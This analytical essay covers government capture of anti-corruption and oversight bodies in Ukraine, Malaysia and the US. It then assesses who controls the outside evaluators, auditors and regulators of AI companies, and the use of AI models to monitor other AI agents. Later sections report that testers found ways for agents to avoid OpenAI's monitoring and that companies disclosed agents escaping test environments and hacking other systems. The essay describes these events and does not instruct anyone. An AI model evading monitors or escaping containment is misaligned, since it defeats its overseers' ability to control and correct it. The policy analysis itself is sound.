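In September, detectives searched the offices of Kravchenko himself while investigating an alleged protection racket for scam call centres. They charged an official whom an anti-corruption prosecutor called Kravchenko's confidant. *How a corruption scandal and loyalty to Zelensky brought down Ukraine’s prosecutor* (Sukhov, 2026) reports that Kravchenko denied involvement and resigned within days, although NABU had not charged him. He then announced that he had named NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, as a criminal suspect, and left Ukraine on what he called a business trip. Meduza's *Ukraine’s prosecutor general resigned, accused the country’s top anti-corruption official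 of crimes* (2026) reports that Kryvonos said he never received the notice. Under the law of July 2025, Kravchenko could have given orders to the prosecutors on the protection racket case.

By late November NABU had charged Chernyshov in a third case. Most of these charges have yet to be decided in court, but they show that the agencies kept investigating powerful people after July 2025, which is the best available evidence that the takeover failed.

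Other agencies still made the work difficult. NABU has no wiretapping system of its own, so the Security Service learns whom NABU is listening to. More than 10,000 officials can look up NABU's search warrants in a court register, often weeks before detectives carry them out. *Why NABU and SAPO expect new attack against them* (Nikolaienko, 2026) reports that login records showed staff of several agencies had searched the register for the Midas case. It also reports that SAPO's head, Oleksandr Klymenko, told parliament that some participants in the July raids had since been promoted.

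### Why the government did it

NABU had charged one of the president's friends and was investigating others when three law-enforcement bodies raided its staff. The next day, parliament gave the head of one of those bodies control over NABU's cases.

The motive for the attack is an inference. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine’s anti-corruption chief on how his agency became a target* (2025), lawmakers from both the governing party and the opposition said anonymously that the president's office had coordinated it because of NABU's cases. The Security Service denied coordinating with parliament. Kryvonos declined to name an organiser and said that the interests of many groups had converged, including some in the opposition. He may well be right, because members of parliament who feared NABU for their own reasons would not have needed instructions.

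Stronger evidence came in November 2025, when a NABU detective, Oleksandr Abakumov, told a parliamentary committee that his colleagues had found personal files on 15 NABU detectives at a money-laundering office used by the Energoatom suspects. Three of the files had been created on 17 July, four days before the raids. One of those concerned Ruslan Mahamedrasulov, a detective on the Energoatom case whom the Security Service then arrested. Abakumov thought that law-enforcement agencies had prepared the files (Sukhov, 2025, *Law enforcement agencies colluded with corruption suspects before attack on anti-graft bodies*).

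If Abakumov is right, suspects were getting help from officials just before the raids. But he works for the agency under attack, and the files do not show that the president or his staff ordered anything.

The official explanation fits the facts less well. The Security Service had raised concerns about the other detained detective, Viktor Husarov, in 2023. According to NABU, the service said in August 2024 that it had found no evidence against him, but arrested him eleven months later, on the eve of the vote. The case against Mahamedrasulov rested partly on a recording about selling hemp to Dagestan, in Russia, though critics hear "Uzbekistan" instead. The service later released more recordings that it said proved the Dagestan link.

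Even if both men were guilty, the law was an odd response. A government that finds two spies in an agency can arrest them, check their colleagues and review the cases they handled. It doesn't need to give a political appointee control over all the agency's cases.

### Malaysia replaces its attorney general

In 2015 Malaysia's prime minister, Najib Razak, achieved much the same result without changing any law. Investigators were examining 1MDB, a state investment fund that he had set up and whose advisory board he chaired. On 2 July the Wall Street Journal reported that investigators had traced nearly $700 million to his personal bank accounts. The attorney general, Abdul Gani Patail, belonged to the task force on the case.

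On 28 July the government announced that Abdul Gani had left office for health reasons, about ten weeks before he was due to retire. The same day Najib dismissed his deputy prime minister, who had criticised the handling of 1MDB. He also gave government jobs to the chairman and several members of the parliamentary committee examining the fund, and the committee had to suspend its inquiry.

Malaysia's constitution makes this kind of takeover easy. The attorney general alone decides whether to start or drop a prosecution, and has no protected tenure. In January 2016 the new attorney general, Mohamed Apandi Ali, announced that the money was a gift from the Saudi royal family, that Najib had committed no crime and that the anti-corruption commission should close its files.

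Najib stayed in power until he lost the 2018 election, but he could not stop investigators abroad. In July 2016 the US Justice Department sued to recover assets bought with money allegedly stolen from the fund. After the election, the new government reopened the case. A court convicted him in July 2020 of taking 42 million ringgit (about $10 million) from a former 1MDB subsidiary, and he went to prison in 2022. In December 2025 another court convicted him of abuse of power and money laundering in the main 1MDB case and sentenced him to a further 15 years.

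The convictions show that Najib was exposed to prosecution when he replaced the attorney general, but they don't prove why he did it. Illness could explain one departure, but not why a critical minister and the leading members of a separate inquiry lost their positions on the same day.

### Inspectors general and the president

The United States is a harder case because the government defends on principle its right to remove overseers. Inspectors general look for fraud, waste and abuse inside federal agencies. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) points out that they have very broad access to an agency's records and know it from within, but they report on policy rather than make it.

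On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". A president may remove an inspector general for almost any reason, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed grounds, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the officials sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

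A new president who replaces all the inspectors general may distrust his predecessor's appointees without having anything specific to hide. No particular investigation explains his choice of whom to remove. Ronald Reagan set a precedent in 1981 when he removed all the inspectors general he had inherited, some of whom he later rehired.

The constitutional argument for such removals is that Article II gives executive power to the president, who cannot answer for officials he cannot dismiss. In *The executive branch needs an executive*, Rogers (2026) makes the case on democratic grounds, since voters can fire a president but not a commissioner. The Supreme Court accepted much of the argument on 29 June 2026, when it ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision "reshapes our government", according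 to *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (Newhouse, 2026).

That case did not concern inspectors general, but it makes stronger protection for them by Congress doubtful. The courts have not accepted every version of the argument, however. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's claim that Article II overrides the laws protecting ordinary civil servants, according to Wagner (2026) in *Judge*.

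Critics reply that voters can hold a president responsible only for what they find out, and that they find out partly through inspectors general. This reply is persuasive for officials who only investigate and report, because removing an auditor who checks whether officials have stolen money may keep voters from learning of any theft. The argument for presidential control is much stronger for officials who make policy. A president who disagrees with a regulator over pollution limits has a democratic claim to decide the matter, because voters can see the new limits and judge them.

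### Warning signs

These cases suggest several signs that outsiders can check without guessing at anyone's motives.

| Sign | Ukraine, 2025 | Malaysia, 2015 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known inquiry into the people making the change, or their allies | Yes, several | Yes, into the prime minister | No specific inquiry identified |
| New control over individual cases | Yes, by law | Yes, through a new attorney general | Only indirectly, through the choice of successors |
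| Removal without proven misconduct | Not of the agencies' heads | Yes, officially for health reasons | Yes |
| Skipped or hurried procedure | New clauses, vote and signature in one day | Replacement shortly before retirement | No notice to Congress |
| Budget cuts | Not a main feature | Not a main feature | Funds withheld later from the inspectors' coordinating council |

Seeking power over individual cases is probably the most informative sign that a government wants to control an agency. A government with honest doubts about an agency's competence can change the agency's budget, training or general priorities, and it rarely needs to decide who handles a particular case, such as one involving a minister's friend.

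Haste is weaker evidence of a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten laws changing an oversight body's powers is an attempted takeover, and that 60% of takeovers but only 10% of honest reforms pass in a single day. A same-day vote then raises the chance that a law is an attempted takeover from 10% to 40%. But if a war leads parliament to pass 30% of honest reforms that quickly, the chance rises only to about 18%. Each sign therefore needs comparing with how the same government usually behaves.

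Budget cuts are the easiest sign to misread, because governments cut budgets for many reasons. A cut to one investigating unit while its parent ministry grows is more suspicious than a cut across the whole government. Years of underfunding can also weaken a body more effectively than an open attack. Bagley cites the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which was so understaffed for years that it was no match for the industries it regulated.

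### Capture or honest disagreement

Warning signs justify a closer look, but an accusation of capture needs more evidence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the volume on preventing capture, argue that the accuser must give an account of the public interest that others could test and dispute, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards that of the regulated, and show that the regulated intended the shift and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should.

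A gas pipeline explosion in California in 2010 killed several people and raised doubts about the federal pipeline regulator. Bagley accepts that the industry might have captured the agency, but lists other explanations. The agency might have lacked money, legal powers or competent staff, or state regulators might have failed instead. It might even have been doing its job, if preventing every explosion would cost more than the public would pay. Poor results alone therefore meet none of the three requirements. An investigator has to ask whether the agency would have acted more zealously without pressure from the industry.

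Carpenter and Moss had industries in mind, but their standard also works when the people under investigation are officials. In Ukraine, the public interest is easy to state because the country had promised its lenders and the EU independent investigations of senior officials. The text of the July law shows the shift away from that interest. The evidence of intent is weakest, since it rests on the timing, the files found at the laundering office and the accounts of anonymous lawmakers. Taken together, the evidence makes an attempted takeover likely, but the case against any particular person is much weaker.

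Malaysia comes closer to meeting the whole standard. The new attorney general closed a case that later ended in convictions, and the man who benefited had the power to arrange it. The US dismissals largely lack the second and third parts. Showing a shift would require evidence of what the new inspectors general failed to investigate, such as complaints they dropped that their predecessors would have pursued. The dismissals were unlawful whether or not anyone finds that evidence.

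People who dislike an agency's decisions often call it captured without proving it. Bagley mentions two former White House officials, Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, who argued in 1986 that environmental and consumer groups would capture regulators and make them regulate too much. Bagley thinks this misuses the term, because those groups were seeking benefits for the public at large. DeMuth and Ginsburg could answer that Bagley is assuming his own view of what benefits the public. This is why Carpenter and Moss want the accuser to state the public interest first, so that opponents can dispute it.

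### Accusing the investigators

People under investigation can also benefit from accusing an agency of being captured. If the public believes that an enemy controls the agency, it will dismiss the agency's findings and see a takeover as a rescue. In July 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had infiltrated NABU. *A new defense for Ukraine's corruption suspects* (Sukhov, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, several current and former officials facing investigation claimed that NABU and SAPO were trying to push Ukraine into a bad peace deal with Russia. Others had long called the agencies tools of Washington.

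Large anonymous Telegram channels spread the peace-deal story. In *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign*, Denisova (2026) reports that Kryvonos said suspects were backing a coordinated campaign. His accusation about hidden motives needs evidence as much as the claims against his agency do.

Honest investigators have trouble answering such claims, because they usually can't discuss a case before bringing charges. When the head of the Security Service asked Kryvonos whether Mahamedrasulov was working on the case involving Mindich, Kryvonos said no. He later explained that any other answer would have harmed the investigation. By then the head of the Security Service had repeated the denial on television as evidence that the arrest had nothing to do with Mindich.

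Some of these accusations are true, so none should be dismissed automatically. An American official who warned about General Gutiérrez in early 1997 would have sounded much like a cartel's propagandist. The accuser's proposed response is more revealing than how alarming the claim is. Someone who sincerely believes that an agency has a few corrupt employees should want an independent court to see the evidence and the remedy to target those employees. UNN's *NABU will request the publication of all materials* reports that Kryvonos asked the Security Service to publish everything it had on the two detectives. An agency with something to hide would be less likely to make that request, though it might if it knew secrecy laws would prevent publication.

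### Which defences work

A fixed term helps if it outlasts a government that might want revenge and that government cannot end it early. Abdul Gani was close to retirement, but his departure still came soon enough to save the prime minister. Protection against removal without cause therefore matters more than the length of the term.

That protection needs to cover indirect removal as well. Ukraine's reorganisation rule lets the prosecutor general abolish a department and leave its prosecutors to choose between a bad job and no job. A sound law would keep investigators on their current cases through any reorganisation and provide a quick remedy. The US inspectors general waited eight months for a court to rule that they had been right, and none got the job back. A court that could suspend a dismissal within days, until it had heard the reasons, would protect an investigation far better than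 one that awards back pay years later.

Such rules offer little protection if a simple majority can quickly repeal them. Parliament could require a larger majority for any change to an oversight body's powers, and a waiting period of perhaps 30 days before the change takes effect. The larger majority might not have stopped the Ukrainian law, which received 263 votes out of 450 nominal seats, unless the threshold had been two-thirds. The delay would have mattered more, because protests began within hours and the government gave way in nine days.

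An independent budget protects an oversight body from gradual cuts, but the source of the money also matters. Two American bank regulators relied on fees from the banks they supervised, and banks could switch regulators by changing their type of licence. Bagley argues that this gave both agencies a reason to be lenient, and recommends funding such agencies from general taxation. Legislators could then cut the funding, so a body that investigates them would be safer with a budget set several years ahead. Control over investigative tools also matters. NABU would be harder to obstruct if it could run its own wiretaps and if the court register kept warrants hidden until detectives had used them.

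Outside funders probably did more than any legal protection to save NABU. Their threats were large and immediate, and the funders also helped reverse the refusal to appoint Tsyvinskyi, who got his post that August. But funders mainly protect the bodies they are watching. The EU fought for two well-known agencies, while the clauses on ordinary prosecutors survived. Foreign support also gives suspects an excuse to call an agency a foreign tool. Funding threats work only on governments that need the money, and Malaysia's did not. Foreign prosecutors could not restore the domestic inquiry there, but they preserved evidence out of Najib's reach.

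Publicity made the other defences effective in Ukraine, where many of the protesters were teenagers and young adults who quickly understood what parliament had done. Publicity works best against a visible change with a clear date. Few people will march about a login record or a prosecutor's transfer to a worse job, so an oversight body should regularly publish such details, including every case taken away from it and the reason given.

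## Judging who controls the oversight of AI companies

The companies that build the most powerful AI models have gained several new kinds of overseer since August 2026. The European Commission now has legal powers over them, six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors, and two of those six have agreements for independent evaluators to work inside the company. Members of Congress also want an American regulator.

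Five questions help show how easily a company could capture each of these arrangements: who appoints the overseer, who pays, who chooses what to examine, who can edit the findings, and who can end the arrangement. If the answer to all five is "the company", the overseer can still be honest, but the public has to rely on the company's goodwill.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who chooses what to examine | Who can edit the findings | Who can end it |
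|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | The company | The company and its auditor, within broad terms | Depends on the contract | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | METR's donors, though Anthropic provides free use of its models | METR, within the access it has | Anthropic can require redactions | Either side |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Anthropic, with their consent | Depends on the evaluator | Both, by agreement | Anthropic, with more control than it has over METR | Either side |
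| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, with their consent | Donors in METR's case; depends on the agreement for the others | Both, by agreement | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays | Either side |
| European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament | The EU budget | The Commission | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | EU lawmakers |
| Proposed US regulator | Probably the president | Probably Congress | The regulator | The regulator, subject to the courts | Congress, though a president could weaken it sooner |

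### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

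The companies had no deadlines until December, when they agreed dates with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, and the pledges are still voluntary.

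Each company picks its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial there. The pressure on auditors to be lenient could be even stronger in AI, because Gujarat had hundreds of factories and only six companies have signed the accord. An auditor who specialises in this work and gets a reputation for being difficult could quickly run out of customers.

The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, so they will largely write the rules that their auditors apply. The audit reports go to the company's own board, so the public may never see a critical one.

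The best argument for the accord is speed. Congress has been slow to pass anything on frontier AI, while the accord should put an auditor in each company within about three months of the signing. The accord's text also says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law. If Congress does so, companies that already have working audit teams will find the law easier to follow, and legislators will have some experience to learn from.

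### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. In October the company announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

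Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the company's arrangement with METR to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

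Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR does well on this test. It is funded by donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It accepts free use of the companies' models, and it now has the money to buy a large part of that use itself, but it could not buy access to Anthropic's private data.

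The arrangement's first large product came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person, and they held about fifteen interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

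METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help competitors. This is plausible, but a company could give the same reason for removing almost anything technical.

The report describes Anthropic's editing rights more broadly than the October announcement does. It says the company could redact any non-public information, without mentioning narrow categories. METR's staff had arrived in August, so the work may have started under older terms. Anyone judging such a report should check the editing rights that applied to it rather than rely on the company's general description.

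METR could at least tell readers that evidence was missing and list what kinds. This is much better than secret editing, because a company that removes too much will look as if it is hiding something. But readers still can't check the conclusion, so they have to trust METR.

In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

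METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. An evaluator meant to flatter Anthropic probably wouldn't have published this. But the finding didn't test METR's relationship with Anthropic very hard, because METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do about a report that threatened an important product or called for an end to a training run.

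Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small for the job and its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

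Social ties matter because people can be slow to suspect their friends. Kim Philby, a Soviet spy in British intelligence, had friends who were among the last to suspect him. Disclosing such ties helps, but METR could also keep staff off assessments of companies where they have close friends. This would be hard because most experts in the field know one another, but it is possible for a team of six.

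Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is the more serious weakness. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its government examiners, Anthropic could dismiss METR, although breaking such a public promise would embarrass the company. It could also gradually weaken the arrangement by answering questions slowly or by relying more on other evaluators, such as SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish.

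In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its access has grown a great deal since then, but it still has no power to make a company do anything.

### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissed researchers

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

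Delaying publication of a finding can matter more than redacting it. If an assessor finds a serious flaw a week before OpenAI releases a model, a two-month delay means customers learn of the flaw after they have started using the model. Some delays are justified, because publishing a security hole before anyone has closed it would help attackers. A fixed maximum, perhaps 30 days unless the assessor agrees to more, would allow for these delays without letting the company choose a convenient date.

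Four assessors should be harder for OpenAI to deceive or reassure than one. The benefit depends on how much their scopes overlap. If each examines a different part of the company, a problem that one misses or agrees to play down will probably stay hidden, just as it would with a single overseer.

Outside evaluators had already proved useful to OpenAI by then. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring an important type of training. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every training run of that type for its strongest models.

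Between the test and its publication, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the two sides disagree about why. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

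The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can welcome an evaluator and still have rules about which files its staff may send, and an employee can break such a rule while doing useful safety work. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the rules in force at the time, what the researchers sent, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. A month later OpenAI announced four assessors, including METR, so the dispute didn't end that relationship, but this is little evidence of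 whether the dismissals were fair.

Whoever is right, the case shows a kind of control that is easy to miss when asking the five questions. An evaluator learns much of what it knows from conversations with staff, and the company decides whether to punish staff for what they say. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may stop answering questions, and neither the evaluator nor the public would notice. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. A written promise not to punish anyone for honest answers to an evaluator would be stronger, especially if someone outside the company decided disputed cases.

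### Regulators with legal powers

The European Commission differs from all these evaluators because the companies did not choose it and cannot dismiss it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

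The first serious test may come soon. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission can't regulate such testing because the AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission has little say over some of the most dangerous things a company does, because these can happen long before a model goes on sale.

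A legal right to inspect a model is also of limited use without people who understand what they are looking at. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with these models, has a contract with METR for technical help in assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR is therefore working with Anthropic, OpenAI and one of their regulators at the same time. This spreads scarce expertise, but it makes the layers of oversight less independent than they look. If METR's methods miss something, every layer may miss it.

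The United States has no comparable regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

Three federal proposals differ in how much they would demand of AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast a model's abilities grow.

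The SAFE AI Act's evaluator system is the closest of the available options to bank examination, because a company could not choose the evaluators, stop their pay or remove them. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and the draft has only one Republican backer.

A president could also take control of a government regulator. The regulator would belong to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will, and since June 2026 even the heads of independent agencies have had little protection from dismissal. A company might therefore influence the regulator through the White House, even if it couldn't influence the inspectors directly. Staff moving between the regulator and the companies it oversees would be another problem, especially where outsiders can't judge the regulator's decisions.

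It would be a mistake to entirely replace private evaluators with public ones. A president who wants to protect a favoured company can replace the leaders of a regulator, but not those of a private evaluator such as METR. A company can get rid of METR by denying it access, but it cannot get rid of a regulator. A law could give independent evaluators a right of access that neither the company nor the president can withdraw alone.

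### Three views of who is capturing whom

People who worry about capture in AI policy often fear opposite dangers. In November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan for binding American rules, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

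The charge that AI companies use regulation to hold back competitors has a precedent, since American railroads used weight limits against competing trucks. Rules with high fixed costs tend to favour large companies. A $20 million yearly risk assessment would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but would cost a start-up with $100 million 20%. A company that helps write the tests can also design them around the precautions it already takes.

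Some parts of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic itself. The waiting period would apply to companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, while the exemption for small developers would remove most of the burden on start-ups. However, a rule that slows down every leading company at once could protect them from competition with each other. In September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

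Other critics fear that companies will use voluntary promises to avoid binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the September accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On this view, the accord's auditors may do some good, but they help the companies mainly by giving legislators a reason to wait.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. They were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned influence over which issues reach the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews don't measure how often what they feared happens.

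OpenAI's conduct in 2023 gives the fear some support. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that he favoured an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems Altman wanted to license. But OpenAI asked for strict rules on future systems in the US, where there was no bill to pass, and for milder rules on its existing systems in the EU, where a law was close to passing.

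Defenders of the current arrangements reply that only the companies have the knowledge and access that good oversight needs. Inspectors can measure a factory's smoke with standard equipment, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. The companies also have secrets worth protecting, because a leak could help a rival or a criminal. Defenders conclude that regulators must work closely with the companies to write useful rules, and that doing so isn't a sign of capture.

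This argument is convincing only about access, which is clearly scarce. METR needed access to compare the two versions of Anthropic's August report. But METR and Redwood Research took just three weeks inside OpenAI to find gaps that the company had left open, so skilled outsiders exist and can find important problems once somebody lets them in. This supports a legal right of access more than it supports leaving access to the companies.

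### Telling the three views apart

The three views predict different behaviour, and the three bills in Congress allow an early test, because a company's position on specific clauses reveals more than its support for "regulation". A company that wants to shut out rivals is likely to support expensive requirements and resist exemptions for small developers. One that wants to avoid binding rules is likely to praise the bills' aims but oppose the parts that could stop a release or make it liable for damage. A company that simply knows more than the government is likely to accept strict powers if competent people hold them, and to offer to train those people.

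Lobbying records and private comments on draft laws would be better evidence than speeches, as the 2023 episode suggests. They would need to be read company by company, because Anthropic has signed the voluntary accord and also asked for binding rules, while its rivals may have signed for different reasons. A single company can also have mixed motives, since it may prefer a law it helped to write over no law, and no law over a strict one.

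An experiment could help to settle whether evaluators chosen by companies are too lenient. Suppose each company's chosen evaluator ran 50 safety tests on a model, and a second evaluator, drawn by lot from a qualified list, repeated ten of them without seeing the first results. Across six companies, this would give 60 comparisons. If the second evaluators kept finding problems that the first had missed, that would suggest that companies were choosing lenient evaluators. Some results would differ anyway, because tests of AI models can be hard to repeat exactly. But those differences should run in both directions, whereas leniency would make the chosen evaluators consistently more favourable. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has made the related point that repeatable tests and skilled evaluators matter alongside access.

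The companies could also make the existing arrangements more credible without waiting for Congress. They could pay auditors through a common fund, let evaluators choose part of what they examine, and have someone neutral review disputed redactions. Contracts could require a company to give several months' notice before ending an arrangement. The evaluator would keep its access during that time and could publish a final report. The auditors' contracts due by 31 December are a good place to start. If a company publishes the terms of its contract, outsiders will be able to answer most of the five questions themselves.

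## Using AI systems to oversee AI systems

AI models now do a large share of the oversight work at AI companies. They grade other models' answers, filter training text, score behaviour to set rewards in training, and monitor systems in daily use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. After one of the company's coding agents finishes a session, the monitor reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning and passes anything suspicious to a person.

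### Why people are handing over the work

The main reason for using AI systems to oversee other AI systems is the volume of work to be checked. Anthropic's model Claude writes a large majority of the new code in the company's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents also produce plans, tool choices and intermediate results, all faster than their users can properly review them.

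Having people check everything would be very expensive. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day and a person needs five minutes to check one. Checking them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. If a model reads every session and passes on 1%, about ten people can check those.

Speed matters too, because an agent can do damage before anyone checks the log. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the fact no longer manages risk effectively once AI systems decide and act on their own. Microsoft funded their research, though their proposal to regulate the whole AI supply chain would burden companies like Microsoft.

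Public regulators face the same pressures. In 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published *The Mills Review* on AI in retail finance. It recommends that the FCA consider using AI agents to sort firms' submissions, test the evidence in them, draft requests for information and watch for patterns across the market. Supervisors now rely heavily on periodic submissions from firms. They can easily miss a problem that spreads through an AI model many firms share, because each firm sees only a small part of it.

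The review would let agents prepare decisions for a person to approve, but it advises against the highest level of autonomy it describes. It also expects that firms' agents will eventually deal directly with the regulator's. If both sides used the same model, one copy would write a firm's report and another would check it.

### An overseer that never applied

A developer appoints an AI system as a monitor, usually because it is capable, cheap and already available. The system doesn't apply for the post, so the adverse selection that is a concern when hiring the head of an anti-corruption agency doesn't arise in the same way. A model also has no salary or career to lose and can't be sent to prison, so it is unclear what the loss *L* in the earlier formula would be.

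Developers can also test a model far more thoroughly than an employer can test a person. They can put an AI monitor through 10,000 staged cases before deploying it, and replace it the same day if it fails. MI6 could not test Kim Philby this way before putting him, a Soviet agent, in charge of its anti-Soviet section.

The comparison holds better once the monitor is in use. Developers often monitor AI systems with a model from the same family, which is a series of models that one developer built in similar ways. Most oversight bodies would bar a person with such close ties to a target from the case.

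The problem is worse with AI overseers because they can be copied. A human infiltrator usually gets one seat on an oversight body, but a developer that uses one model for all its monitoring has the same overseer in every seat. Anything that model tends to miss will go unnoticed throughout the company, much as a five-member panel adds no protection when one minister picks all five members.

The developer's motives matter as well. A company under pressure to release a product may prefer a monitor that raises few alarms. Such a monitor would serve the company's interests even if it had no motives of its own.

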